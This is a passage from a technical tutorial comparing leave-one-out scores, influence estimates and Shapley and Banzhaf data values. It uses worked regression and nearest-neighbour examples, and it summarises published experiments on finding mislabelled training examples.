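| Leave-one-out score | 0.184 | −0.399 |
| Its influence estimate | 0.146 | −0.233 |
| Shapley value | 0.385 | −0.281 |

C's single-item gain is exactly zero, because a model trained on C alone predicts zero everywhere, as it did before it had any data. In the full set, however, C lowers θ from 2/3 to 2/7, and removing it cuts the test loss from 0.510 to 0.111. Selecting every item with a gain of zero or more would therefore keep C, the only harmful point.

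A's leave-one-out score, however, understates how much A helps, because its copy, B, stays in the set and still pulls θ upwards. Removing A from the full set worsens the outcome by only 0.184. Then removing B worsens it by another 0.306. The total is 0.490, more than twice 0.184.

Copies can reduce each other's leave-one-out scores to zero, as in the earlier game with two duplicates. The same happens in every cluster of two or more points in the model of *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026). In the regression, A keeps some of its score because the penalty and C hold θ below 1, so a second copy is still useful.

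The Shapley value lies between the two scores for both points, but it isn't their midpoint (0.467 for A) because the three points interact as a group as well as in pairs. For example, A adds 0.139 when only B is present and 0.184 when both B and C are present, because C makes the model worse and leaves more room for A to improve it.

### Why a single point needs a starting model

Without a penalty, one point does not determine a line with a slope and an intercept, because infinitely many lines pass through it. With p features, one point gives one equation for p unknown weights. The model in the example has no intercept, so A alone would determine θ without a penalty, but the empty set would give 0/0 for θ and leave v(∅) undefined.

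The penalty solves both problems by supplying a starting model, θ = 0. In this example, it has the same effect as an extra training point at (1, 0) that is always present. In the empty context, only this extra point limits A's effect on θ, so A's single-item gain depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. The gain is 0.992 for λ = 0.1, 0.75 for λ = 1 and 0.174 for λ = 10. A's leave-one-out score varies much less (0.195, 0.184 and 0.105 for the same values of λ) because the other two training points also help to determine θ.

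The starting value matters too. If the penalty held θ near 1 instead of 0, the model would predict correctly before training. A's single-item gain would then be 0 and C's would be −0.64, so the single-item gains would miss A's help. The leave-one-out scores would be 0.118 for A and −0.327 for C, with the same signs as before.

The gains are easy to compute given a starting model. When the starting weights are zero, training on one example with feature vector x and label y gives the weights xy/(λ + ‖x‖²), which take about p operations to compute.

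### The exact leave-one-out formula

In the general case, let xᵢ be the feature vector of example i, and let rᵢ be its residual, meaning its label minus the full model's prediction for it. Let M = λI + Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ be the total curvature of the penalised training loss. The influence estimate of how much example i changes the weights is M⁻¹xᵢrᵢ. The exact change, with θ̂₋ᵢ for the weights after removal, is

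θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ = M⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ

The leverage hᵢ is how much the model's prediction for example i rises when the label yᵢ rises by 1. In the three-point example, raising C's label by 1 raises θ by 2/7 and the prediction for C by 4/7, so C's leverage is 4/7. A and B each have a leverage of 1/7. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes leverage as a measure of whether an example's features are outliers compared with those of the other examples. Leverage doesn't depend on the example's own label.

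With one parameter, the proof takes three lines. Write T for 1 + Σx², so that the full model satisfies Tθ̂ = Σxy. After the removal of example i, the same equation reads

(T − xᵢ²) θ̂₋ᵢ = Tθ̂ − xᵢyᵢ

Subtracting this from (T − xᵢ²) θ̂ gives

(T − xᵢ²)(θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ) = xᵢyᵢ − xᵢ²θ̂ = xᵢrᵢ

Since hᵢ = xᵢ²/T, the divisor T − xᵢ² equals T(1 − hᵢ), which gives the formula. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, use the same subtraction to prove a version for any number of features and any set of removed examples, with or without a penalty.

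The exact change equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. The estimate uses the curvature T of the full training set, but removing an example also removes the curvature it contributed. With less curvature, the parameters move further than the estimate predicts. The exact change in θ is 7/6 times the estimate for A and 7/3 times the estimate for C.

The formula is exact for the parameters and for any prediction, but a loss is not linear in θ, so it is safer to calculate the new θ first and put it into the loss than to multiply the parameter change by a slope. The slope of the utility at the full model is 10/7. Multiplying A's exact parameter change by this slope gives 0.170, which is closer to the true score of 0.184 than the influence estimate of 0.146. For C, the same calculation gives −0.544, which overshoots the true −0.399 by almost as much as the influence estimate of −0.233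 falls short of it. The loss flattens as θ approaches 1, so a straight line overstates the improvement. In C's influence estimate, this overstatement offsets part of the error from leaving out the leverage correction.

At the empty set, the slope instead overestimates the change, as it did in the earlier one-parameter model. Adding A doubles the curvature there, so θ moves by ½ instead of the predicted 1.

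### Unusual points

Leverage matters most for points far from the rest. Suppose C lies at (10, 0) instead of (2, 0). Its leverage is then 100/103, and the full model has θ = 0.019. Without C, θ would be 0.667, but the influence estimate of the change is only −0.019. This estimate is smaller in size than when C lay at (2, 0), although the true effect is larger.

The estimate shrinks because an extreme point pulls the fitted line almost through itself. According to *Influence Sketching* (2016), the line follows such points as they move, which leaves them with small residuals. The influence estimate multiplies the residual by the inverse of a large curvature, and both factors fall as the point moves away.

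Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, proved that an outlier's influence estimate tends to zero as its features and label both go to infinity. They also simulated 1,000 points with a true slope of −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The fitted slope was close to 1 with the outlier and nearly −1 without it. The influence function ranked one of the ordinary points as the most influential, while the exact formula ranked the outlier first.

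The correction also matters when a model has many parameters. Without a penalty, the leverages of all n examples sum to p, the number of parameters, so their average is p/n. If examples far outnumber parameters, most leverages are tiny and the influence estimate is nearly exact for typical points. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extended the division by 1 − h to logistic regression, where it is only approximate. They added mislabelled images to a training set of cars and trucks, and compared the predicted effect of removing each one with what happened when it was removed. The plain estimates were typically too small, and the rescaled ones were much closer to the actual effects.

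Rubinstein and Hopkins also explain why influence estimates often rank examples well despite being too small. If all examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h multiplies every score by about the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when leverage differs greatly between examples.

### When the top-ranked point is the wrong one

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, even in ordinary linear regression, the influence function can pick the wrong example when used to find the one whose removal raises a test prediction most. In their construction, all the labels lie exactly on a linear function except those of two examples, and the test point is a weighted average of those two. Removing any other example cannot raise the prediction, so the right choice is one of these two. If they have different leverages, there is always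 some ratio between their label errors for which the influence function ranks the lower-leverage example first, although removing the other raises the prediction more.

A fourth point in the running example shows the same failure. Let D = (0.1, 6.5), which has almost no leverage but a label far from the line, and let the outcome be the prediction for the test point, which equals θ. The influence estimates of how much θ falls are 0.092 when D is removed and 0.089 when A is removed. The actual falls are 0.092 for D and 0.103 for A. The estimate for D is right because D's leverage is close to zero, but the estimate for A is a seventh too low, so the estimates wrongly rank D above A.

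Hu and colleagues chose their test point to make the proof possible. They point out that the result also holds for a range of nearby test points, but it shows only that the failure can happen, not how often. In linear regression the failure is easy to correct, since dividing by 1 − h gives the exact score.

### Amplification

Even when leave-one-out scores are computed exactly, the two points with the highest scores are not always the most influential pair. Hu and colleagues proved this and separated two causes, which they call amplification and cancellation.

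Amplification means that removing a group has a larger effect than the sum of its members' scores. It is strongest for copies. If the training set contains c copies of an example with leverage h each, then

(change in θ from removing all c copies) / (change from removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

The ratio is greater than c whenever there are at least two copies with nonzero leverage, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For A and B, c is 2 and h is 1/7, so the ratio is 2.4. Removing one copy lowers θ by 5/42, and removing both lowers it by 2/7. For the utility, the ratio is higher, at 2.66 (0.490 divided by 0.184), because the loss also gets steeper as θ falls.

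Changing D's label to 7.5 gives D the highest exact score for θ of any point. The table shows why the best pair does not include D.

| Removed | θ | Fall in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.392 | – |
| D | 0.286 | 0.107 |
| A | 0.291 | 0.101 |
| D and A | 0.167 | 0.226 |
| A and B | 0.150 | 0.243 |

The two highest-scoring points are D and either A or B, and removing that pair lowers θ by 0.226. Removing A and B instead lowers θ by 0.243, even though each has a lower score than D, because together they contribute much of the curvature.

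Near-copies cause the same problem in larger datasets. Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 points with a slope of −1 and added a distant cluster of ten others. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. They then used the influence function and, separately, the exact leave-one-out scores to look for the ten points whose removal would lower the slope most. Both selections included a mixture of cluster points and ordinary points, and removing the selected points did not make the slope negative.

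### Cancellation

Cancellation occurs when two examples each have a positive score, but removing both has a smaller effect than removing just one of them. This can't happen to θ in the one-parameter model. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a formula showing that if two points each lower a single coefficient when removed alone, removing both lowers it by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. Cancellation therefore requires at least two parameters, and it can occur when fitting a line with an intercept.

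We fit a least-squares line, without a penalty, to the four points (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 3). The outcome is the line's prediction at x = 1.

| Removed | Prediction at x = 1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.400 | – |
| (−2, 1) | 1.286 | 0.114 |
| (2, 3) | −0.143 | 1.543 |
| (1, 0) | 2.154 | −0.754 |
| (−2, 1) and (2, 3) | 0 | 1.400 |
| (1, 0) and (2, 3) | −2.000 | 3.400 |

The two end points are the only ones with positive scores, so a method based on single scores removes both. The prediction then falls by 1.4, which is less than the fall of 1.543 from removing (2, 3) alone.

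This happens because removing (2, 3) changes the sign of the left end point's effect on the prediction. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and with all four points present, the label of (−2, 1) has a weight of 0.05. Without (2, 3), its weight is −0.143, because a high label on the left then mainly tilts the line downwards to the right. The single score is correct for the full set but no longer applies once another point is missing.

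The point (1, 0) in the table has a negative score because removing it alone raises the prediction by 0.754. But it belongs to the most influential pair, because once (2, 3) is removed, only (1, 0) keeps the fitted line from dropping at x = 1.

### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Both examples suggest rescoring the remaining points after each removal, which Hu and colleagues call the adaptive greedy algorithm. It removes the point with the highest score, refits the model, recomputes the other scores, and repeats until it has removed enough points. In the four-point example, it removes (2, 3) first. The score of (−2, 1) then drops from 0.114 to −0.143, while that of (1, 0) rises from −0.754 to 1.857, so the algorithm removes (1, 0) next and finds the best pair.

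Hu and colleagues proved that, in their two-error construction, recomputing finds the best pair despite cancellation if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. Otherwise, the first removal is wrong and later steps can't undo it. In the example with D = (0.1, 7.5), the algorithm removes D and then A, and never evaluates A and B together. Recomputing therefore doesn't fix amplification in general, although it often helps. For instance, removing A raises B's leave-one-out score for the utility from 0.184 to 0.306, which reveals the hidden part of B's contribution.

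Hu and colleagues tested the method on 1,030 concrete samples, using eight features to predict the strength of each and 50 samples as test points. Groups chosen with recomputed scores had a larger average effect than groups chosen with the original exact scores at every group size they tried. In a second test, they built 1,000 artificial examples containing two clusters of 50 with errors in opposite directions. The two methods did about equally well for groups of up to 50, and recomputing was clearly better for larger groups, after the first cluster had been removed.

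Huang and colleagues applied a stricter test, asking whether each method could find a set of at most 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient. In gene-expression measurements with 65,539 data points, removing 172 turned a slope of 0.536 slightly negative. Influence estimates and exact single scores both failed to reverse the sign, even when allowed to remove about 656 points. Recomputing the exact scores found the 172 points. It also succeeded on house prices in Ames, Iowa, where removing three of 340 homes reversed the sign of the relationship between pool area and price. Recomputing passed every realistic test they ran, although it can fail on datasets designed to defeat it.

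Recomputing exact scores after each removal takes roughly one extra round of scoring per removed example. On simulated data with 75,000 examples and 50 features, Huang and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for influence estimates, 0.05 seconds for exact leave-one-out scores and 75.5 seconds for recomputing exact scores. In linear regression, then, there is little reason to settle for the influence estimate, and a minute or so of computing is usually acceptable when groups matter. Computing time grows quickly when each refit means training a network. For a small neural network with 5,000 training images, Hu and colleagues needed about 28 hours to choose groups of up to 50 images for 50 test images, even though they removed five images at a time and restarted training from the previous weights.

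For a single coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig find the best group of k examples exactly, without trying every group. Trying every group of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. They write the effect of removing a group as a ratio, the sum of xᵢrᵢ over the group divided by the curvature that remains. They start with a guess η for the largest possible ratio, give each example the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², take the k highest, and use that group's actual ratio as the next η. The ηxᵢ² term accounts for the curvature lost with each example in the group, whereas a leave-one-out score accounts only for the curvature lost when one example is removed by itself.

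In the example with D = (0.1, 7.5), the search starts from η = 0 and selects D and A, whose ratio is 0.226. With η = 0.226, the scores of A and B rise to 0.833 while D's stays at 0.748, so the next round selects A and B. The round after that selects the same pair, so the search stops. Each round takes time proportional to the number of examples. If there are other features, Konrad and Kuschnig first subtract the parts of the label and of the chosen feature that the others predict. They don't recalculate these parts for each group, so the search is exact only for the adjusted data.

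## Both scores in a nearest-neighbour classifier

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by finding the K training examples most similar to it, its neighbours, and taking a vote among their labels. Training only stores the examples, so removing one requires no retraining. We can sort the training examples by distance once, then find v(S) for any context S by skipping the examples not in S. This lets us examine all the contexts between the empty set and the full set, which leave-one-out scores and single-item gains don't use.

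### Four training points

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier has four training points, numbered by their distance from the test point. Points 1, 2 and 4 have the test point's true label, and point 3 has a different one. The utility v(S) is 1 if the nearest point in S has the true label and 0 otherwise, and v(∅) is 0. The table gives each point's average marginal contribution for each context size.

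| Point | Label | No others (single-item gain) | One other | Two others | All three others (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/12 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

All four leave-one-out scores are zero. Removing point 1 makes point 2, which has the same label, the nearest neighbour, and removing any other point doesn't change the nearest neighbour. As with exact duplicates, however, removing both points 1 and 2 lowers the utility, here from 1 to 0.

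The single-item gains do not depend on distance. Point 4 has the same gain as point 1, although point 4 decides the prediction only when every other point is absent. Neither score reflects the one case in which point 3 does harm, when adding it to the set containing only point 4 turns a right prediction into a wrong one.

### The recursion for Shapley values

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, showed how to compute the Shapley values without going through the contexts. Their utility is the number of right labels among the K nearest points in S, divided by K. Let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th nearest of the n training points has the right label and 0 otherwise. If n is at least K, then

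φₙ = cₙ/n

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K] × [min(K, i)/i]

The first line covers the farthest point. If the points arrive in random order, the farthest one becomes a neighbour only if fewer than K others arrived before it, which has probability K/n. It then adds cₙ/K, so its average gain is (K/n)(cₙ/K) = cₙ/n.

The second line compares points i and i+1 as alternative additions to the same context. No other training point lies between them in the ranking, so either one would displace the same neighbour. The utilities differ by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K if the context contains fewer than K of the i−1 closer points, and are equal otherwise. In a random order, the added point is equally likely to take any of the i positions among itself and those closer points, so the probability that fewer than K of them precede it is min(K, i)/i.

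For the four points, the recursion gives

φ₄ = 1/4

φ₃ = 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12

φ₂ = −1/12 + 1/2 = 5/12

φ₁ = 5/12 + 0 = 5/12

The values sum to 1, which is v(N) − v(∅). Points 1 and 2 tie because they have the same label and are next to each other in the ranking. Jia, Dao and colleagues mention such ties as a drawback of using the values for other classifiers.

Scoring n training points takes on the order of n log n operations per test point, mostly for sorting. With one neighbour, Jia, Dao and colleagues needed an average of 11 seconds per test point to score a million ImageNet photographs, and 203 seconds to score ten million Flickr photographs. For a whole test set, they average each training point's values over the test points.

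### More than one neighbour

With the same utility and more than K training points, the leave-one-out score also has a simple formula, which Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019) give in *Scalability vs. Utility*:

leave-one-out score of point i = (cᵢ − c_K₊₁)/K if i ≤ K, and 0 otherwise

Removing one of the K neighbours brings in the next-nearest point, so the removed neighbour's leave-one-out score is non-zero only if this swap changes the number of correct labels. The single-item gain is cᵢ/K, which depends only on whether the point's own label is correct. The next table shows both formulas and the recursion applied to the same four points.

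| K | Single-item gains | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5/12, 5/12, −1/12, 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 5/12, 5/12, −1/12, 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 0, 0, −1/3, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, −1/12, 1/4 |

The leave-one-out scores change completely with K because they all depend on the label of the one point that replaces a removed neighbour. With two neighbours, the replacement is point 3, so points 1 and 2 look valuable. With three, the replacement is point 4, and only the point with the wrong label has a non-zero score. Point 3 has the same Shapley value in all three rows.

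Jia, Wu and colleagues also asked whether a score predicts which of two training points would help more when added to a fresh random set of data. They proved that, under a mild condition on the data, Shapley values correctly order any two points with different scores. Their guarantee for leave-one-out covers only pairs within the K nearest neighbours. Every point beyond those neighbours has a leave-one-out score of zero, so leave-one-out cannot rank those points.

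### The empty set again

Dividing by K distorts the utility of small contexts. If a classifier with K = 5 has only one training point, and that point has the right label, the classifier predicts the right label with certainty, but its utility is 1/5. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, instead divide by the number of neighbours present and set v(∅) to 1/C, the accuracy of random guessing among C classes. They derive a new recursion that also takes on the order of n log n operations.

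In the example with one neighbour and two classes, this changes only v(∅), which rises from 0 to 1/2. That lowers every gain by 1/2 and every Shapley value by 1/8. The point with the wrong label now has a negative gain.

*On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) reports that some training points harm the classifier despite having positive Shapley values. One likely reason is that the empty training set is given a value of zero, v(∅) = 0. Suppose a training point is the farthest from every test point and its label matches half of them, as a random label would with two balanced classes. Its Shapley value is then 1/n for each match and 0 for each mismatch, so the average is positive, at 1/(2n). If v(∅) were 1/2 instead, the average would be zero in a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

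### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value averages an item's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts, weighting each equally. *Data Banzhaf* recommended this rule for noisy utilities. Most subsets of a large set contain about half its items, so the empty and full contexts have almost no weight. For the four points and one neighbour, the values are 3/8, 3/8, −1/8 and 1/8.

When the classifier uses one neighbour, the i-th nearest point matters only in contexts that contain none of the i−1 closer points. These contexts have a total weight of 1/2ⁱ⁻¹ in the Banzhaf value and 1/i in the Shapley value, so Banzhaf values shrink much faster with distance. For the 20th nearest point, the Banzhaf weight is about one in 500,000 and the Shapley weight is one in 20.

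Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, studied these values with a majority vote, where v is 1 if the right label wins and 0 if it loses or ties. They illustrate the weakness of leave-one-out with a two-dimensional dataset and K = 5, in which only three training points have non-zero scores. This is because, with two classes and equally weighted votes, removing a point can change the result only if the vote is 3–2 and the point is in the majority.

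When Zhang and colleagues duplicated every training point, all the leave-one-out scores became zero, while most of the non-zero Shapley and Banzhaf values remained non-zero. With K = 5, duplication must make every leave-one-out score zero. The five nearest points are then two pairs of copies and one copy from a third pair, whose other copy is the sixth nearest. In a 3–2 vote, the two pairs have opposite labels, so the fifth point belongs to the majority and so does its copy. Removing any majority point brings in that copy, so the result stays the same.

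Zhang and colleagues also added randomly labelled points in a distant corner. The original points' Banzhaf values did not change, but their total Shapley value fell by more than 25% because the distant points received some of the credit. This matters if the scores determine payments, since someone could submit useless data to collect a share. But good points can also have Banzhaf values close to zero. If a test point has many neighbours of its own class, removing any one of them leaves the majority unchanged in most contexts, so none of them appears important.

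### Counting contexts instead of listing them

Zhang and colleagues proved that computing Banzhaf values for nearest neighbours with weighted votes is #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm for arbitrary weights is unlikely. With equal votes, they avoid this difficulty by counting the contexts in which a point changes the result. In the four-point example, point 1 changes the result in the empty context and in the two contexts that include point 3 but not point 2, one with point 4 and one without. That makes three of the eight possible contexts, or 3/8.

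For larger K, the algorithm builds one table for the points closer than i and another for those farther away. Each table records how many subsets produce each vote margin. Adding a point to a table takes one addition per entry, because every subset either includes the point or leaves it out. The algorithm also tracks the label of the neighbour that point i would displace. Combining the two tables gives the count for point i, and all points share the same tables.

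The algorithm's running time is on the order of nK² after sorting, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of training points. It scored a million training points for one test point within a ten-hour limit. Computing exact Shapley values for the same majority vote exceeded that limit at 10,000 points, and trying every subset exceeded it at 30. The recursion of Jia, Dao and colleagues is faster, but it requires a utility that counts correct labels instead of taking a majority vote.

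### Experiments with the values

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores on 12 classification datasets, using samples of several thousand points and K = 5. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring points first and measured how quickly a nearest-neighbour classifier lost accuracy. Majority-vote Banzhaf and Shapley values often caused the sharpest drops. When they removed points by leave-one-out score, accuracy levelled off early, presumably because most points tied at zero. In a second test, they built a training set from the highest-scoring points. Shapley and Banzhaf values did about equally well, and both did better than leave-one-out scores and random selection. Both tests measured the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so they favour scores computed for that kind of classifier.

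Some other scores were better than Banzhaf values at finding wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the training labels and measured how well the lowest scores identified the flipped points, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection. On MNIST, the influence function scored 0.48, Shapley values based on the share of right labels 0.45, weighted Banzhaf values 0.30, and leave-one-out 0.18, its highest score on any dataset. A wrong label among many right ones always lowers the share of right labels but rarely changes the majority.

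For the same reason, correcting such a label may not improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of the points with the lowest share-based Shapley values, the first few flips often had no effect. Flipping the labels of the points with the lowest majority-vote Banzhaf values raised accuracy considerably, although many of those labels were not among the ones deliberately flipped beforehand. The better score therefore depends on whether the aim is to find every wrong label or to use a limited number of expert checks on the labels that affect predictions.

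### Models that need retraining

Averaging over contexts takes little computation here because v(S) requires no training and huge numbers of contexts share the same marginal contribution. In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) write that they know of no other widely used model whose exact Shapley values are so easy to compute. For models that need retraining, Jia, Wu and colleagues found that Ghorbani and Zou's sampling methods could handle about a thousand training points with logistic regression or a shallow network, but not larger datasets or deep networks in a reasonable time.

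Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, try to carry over some of the saving by scoring only the training points that can affect a given prediction, such as those in the same leaf of a decision tree. The result is exact if the other points have no effect. Otherwise, under a stability assumption, the error is at most half the total strength of the interactions with the excluded points. This error can be large. If we kept only the nearest of the four points, its value would be 1 instead of 5/12, because the calculation would ignore the points that could replace it.

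Even with an exact restriction, computing the scores takes many training runs. Yang and colleagues prove that any correct algorithm must train at least once on every distinct subset that affects a score, and 20 relevant points have more than a million subsets. They also warn that the restriction may not suit models in which every example can affect all the parameters, such as many neural networks.

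Another option is to replace the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares the network's internal features. Jia, Dao and colleagues found that with one neighbour, such a classifier reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet, compared with 87% and 82% for logistic regression on the same features. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the Shapley values computed with the two kinds of classifier were correlated. Jia, Wu and colleagues add that the features should come from a network trained on other data. Otherwise the scored examples have already helped shape the features, and removing one from the lookup does not undo its effect on them. Even with suitable features, the scores measure contributions to the substitute classifier, so retraining the network without an example could change the network even if the example's leave-one-out score is zero.

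## Finding mislabelled examples in small classifiers

Researchers often compare data scores by changing the labels of some training examples, scoring every example, and counting how many of the changed ones rank near the bottom. A wrong label should make the classifier worse, so a mislabelled example should score low. Leave-one-out has often done little better than chance on this test. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers with a few hundred to a few thousand training examples, because sampling Shapley values takes too many training runs for larger training sets.

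### The two standard tests

In one form of the flip test, someone inspects the examples from the lowest score upwards, and a curve shows what share of the flipped labels they have found so far. In another, a rule flags some of the low-scoring examples as mislabelled, and the F1 score summarises the result:

F1 = 2 × (flipped examples flagged) / (all examples flagged + all flipped examples)

Flagging examples at random gives an F1 above zero, and the score depends on how many examples the rule flags. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a rule flags 500 examples at random, it finds about 100 of the wrong ones, so its F1 is about 200/700, or 0.29. If 20 of 200 labels are wrong, flagging every example gives an F1 of 0.18.

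The removal test deletes examples in score order and retrains the model along the way. Accuracy should drop quickly if the highest-scoring examples are removed first, and hold steady or improve if the lowest-scoring ones are. A variant starts from few or no examples and adds the rest in score order.

Neither test checks a score against its own definition. An exact leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing one example from a given training set. If the score doesn't reveal a wrong label, the label may make no difference while the other examples are present. In the removal test, only the first deletion matches the leave-one-out definition. Every later deletion is made from a smaller training set, so the test measures group effects, which single scores can predict badly even in linear regression. Similarly, only the first addition to an empty set would check a single-item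 gain.

### Leave-one-out against Shapley values

In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou ran the flip test on three classifiers, using 1,000 separate examples to measure accuracy.

| Data | Classifier | Training examples | Flipped labels | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | Naive Bayes, which treats words as independent | 3,000 | 600 | Close to random |
| Photographs of five kinds of flower | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained network | 1,000 | 100 | Reasonably good |
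| Pictures of T-shirts and shirts | Small convolutional network | 1,000 | 100 | Close to random |

Estimated Shapley values found the flipped labels with the fewest inspections in all three cases. Ghorbani and Zou reported the results as curves, without F1 scores.

Ghorbani and Zou also ran removal and addition tests on UK Biobank medical records, using logistic regression to predict breast or skin cancer from training sets of 1,000 patients each. Accuracy was 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, which is barely better than guessing. According to *Data Shapley* (2019), a blog post about the work, removing the patients with the highest leave-one-out scores hurt the model only slightly more than removing patients at random. For the addition test, they trained another model to predict a patient's score from their record, then used it to choose new patients from a pool of 2,000.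 Choosing by predicted Shapley value improved accuracy faster than choosing by predicted leave-one-out score or at random.

Jia, Wu and colleagues found the same order on clothing images with 10% of the labels flipped. They also trained logistic regression on 1,000 MNIST digits and tested it on handwritten digits from a different collection, where its accuracy was 31.7%. They then scored the training images by their effect on that second collection and retrained on only those with positive scores. Accuracy rose to 44.9% with estimated Shapley values but fell to 29.4% with leave-one-out scores.

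Jiang and colleagues used their OpenDataVal benchmark in 2023 to compare eleven methods on nine datasets. They flipped 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels in a training set of 1,000 examples, trained logistic regression on it, and measured accuracy on 100 validation examples. They then split the scores into a high and a low cluster and flagged the examples in the low one. Over 50 repetitions, leave-one-out found flipped labels about as well as random scores did, while Shapley and Beta Shapley values did clearly better. In the removal test, leave-one-out was slightly better than random. Decision trees and support vector machines gave a broadly similar ranking of the methods.

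Data-OOB, the best method for finding flipped labels, trains many models on random samples of the data and scores each example by how often the models that weren't trained on it predict its label correctly. On one dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for nearest-neighbour Shapley values and 0.29 for random scores. Data-OOB doesn't measure an example's contribution, though. An example whose label is easy to predict is probably labelled correctly, but the model may be just as accurate without it. When Jiang and colleagues removed the examples that Data-OOB scored highest, accuracy often fell less than when they removed examples at random.

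These comparisons are from 2019 to 2023, but leave-one-out also did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 flip test on nearest-neighbour classifiers, described in the previous section.

### Why a single example is hard to see in a full training set

Using accuracy as the utility causes part of the difficulty. With 100 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of one percentage point. If removing a training example would turn 0.1% of possible test cases from right to wrong, there is a 90% chance that none of those cases is among the 100, and the leave-one-out score is then zero. Many examples therefore tie at zero, and many of the nonzero scores depend on which validation examples were chosen.

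Leave-one-out can do much better with a finer measure than validation accuracy. Koh and Liang found flipped spam labels quickly using influence estimates of each email's effect on its own loss. This loss changes smoothly and depends directly on the email's label. The poor results above are therefore evidence only against leave-one-out with validation accuracy.

Larger contexts also shrink the effect that the score must detect. Kwon and Zou note that when the utility is a log-likelihood, an example's marginal contribution to a context of k other examples is, under mild conditions, at most of the order of 1/k². A context ten times larger can make the contribution a hundred times smaller. This would not affect the ranking if the noise shrank equally fast.

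To study the noise, Kwon and Zou kept one example fixed and drew the other n − 1 at random. For each context size, the signal is the example's average marginal contribution over many such draws, and the noise is how much that contribution varies from one draw to the next. Each of the other examples belongs to a share k/(n−1) of the contexts of size k. Replacing it therefore changes the average contribution by only about that share of its effect on a single context. Adding up the variances from all n − 1 examples gives

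variance of the marginal contribution ≈ k²ζ/n

where ζ is the variance due to one member of the context.

Kwon and Zou proved this for context sizes that grow more slowly than √n, which excludes leave-one-out. Even for those sizes, the formula is inconclusive because ζ also tends to fall as contexts grow. Their experiments provide stronger evidence. In simulations with 500 training examples, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as contexts grew, for both regression and classification. Kwon and Zou then flipped 10% of the labels in training sets of 200. Correctly labelled and flipped examples had clearly different marginal contributions in small contexts, but their confidence bands overlapped in contexts of more than about 150 examples on all four datasets shown.

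The noise in this analysis comes from the choice of the other training examples. It is an error if someone uses the score to judge the example itself, for instance to decide whether its label is wrong, but not if they only want to know what happens when they delete that example from one fixed dataset.

Jia, Wu and colleagues give a related argument for differentially private training, which adds randomness so that no single example can have much effect on the resulting model. The guarantee is usually weaker for small training sets. Let ε′(k) be the largest effect that it allows one example to have in a training set of size k. With n training examples, no leave-one-out score can exceed ε′(n−1), and no Shapley value can exceed the average of ε′(1) to ε′(n−1). If ε′(k) is proportional to 1/k, the limit for Shapley values is about 7.5 times the limit for leave-one-out with 1,000 examples. They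 extend the result to stable learning algorithms, whose resulting model changes little when one example is removed.

However, this compares only upper limits. Actual Shapley values may be far below their upper limit, and a higher limit does not guarantee that good and bad examples receive different scores. By the same reasoning, the smallest contexts have the highest limit, although a private model trained on one or two examples may be mostly noise.

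### Giving more weight to small contexts

Kwon and Zou designed Beta Shapley to use the contexts where the signal is clearest. The weights have two settings, α and β. One way to read their formula is as a recipe for drawing contexts. First draw a number t between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, with density proportional to

t^(β−1) (1−t)^(α−1)

A context includes each of the other examples with probability t, which is drawn at random for that context. The score is the example's average marginal contribution over these contexts. The average value of t is β/(α+β), so raising α favours small contexts and raising β favours large ones. Setting both to 1 makes every t equally likely and gives the Shapley value.

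With 200 training examples and α = 16, β = 1, the average context contains about 12 other examples. The empty context has a weight of 16/215 (about 7%), compared with 0.5% in the Shapley value.

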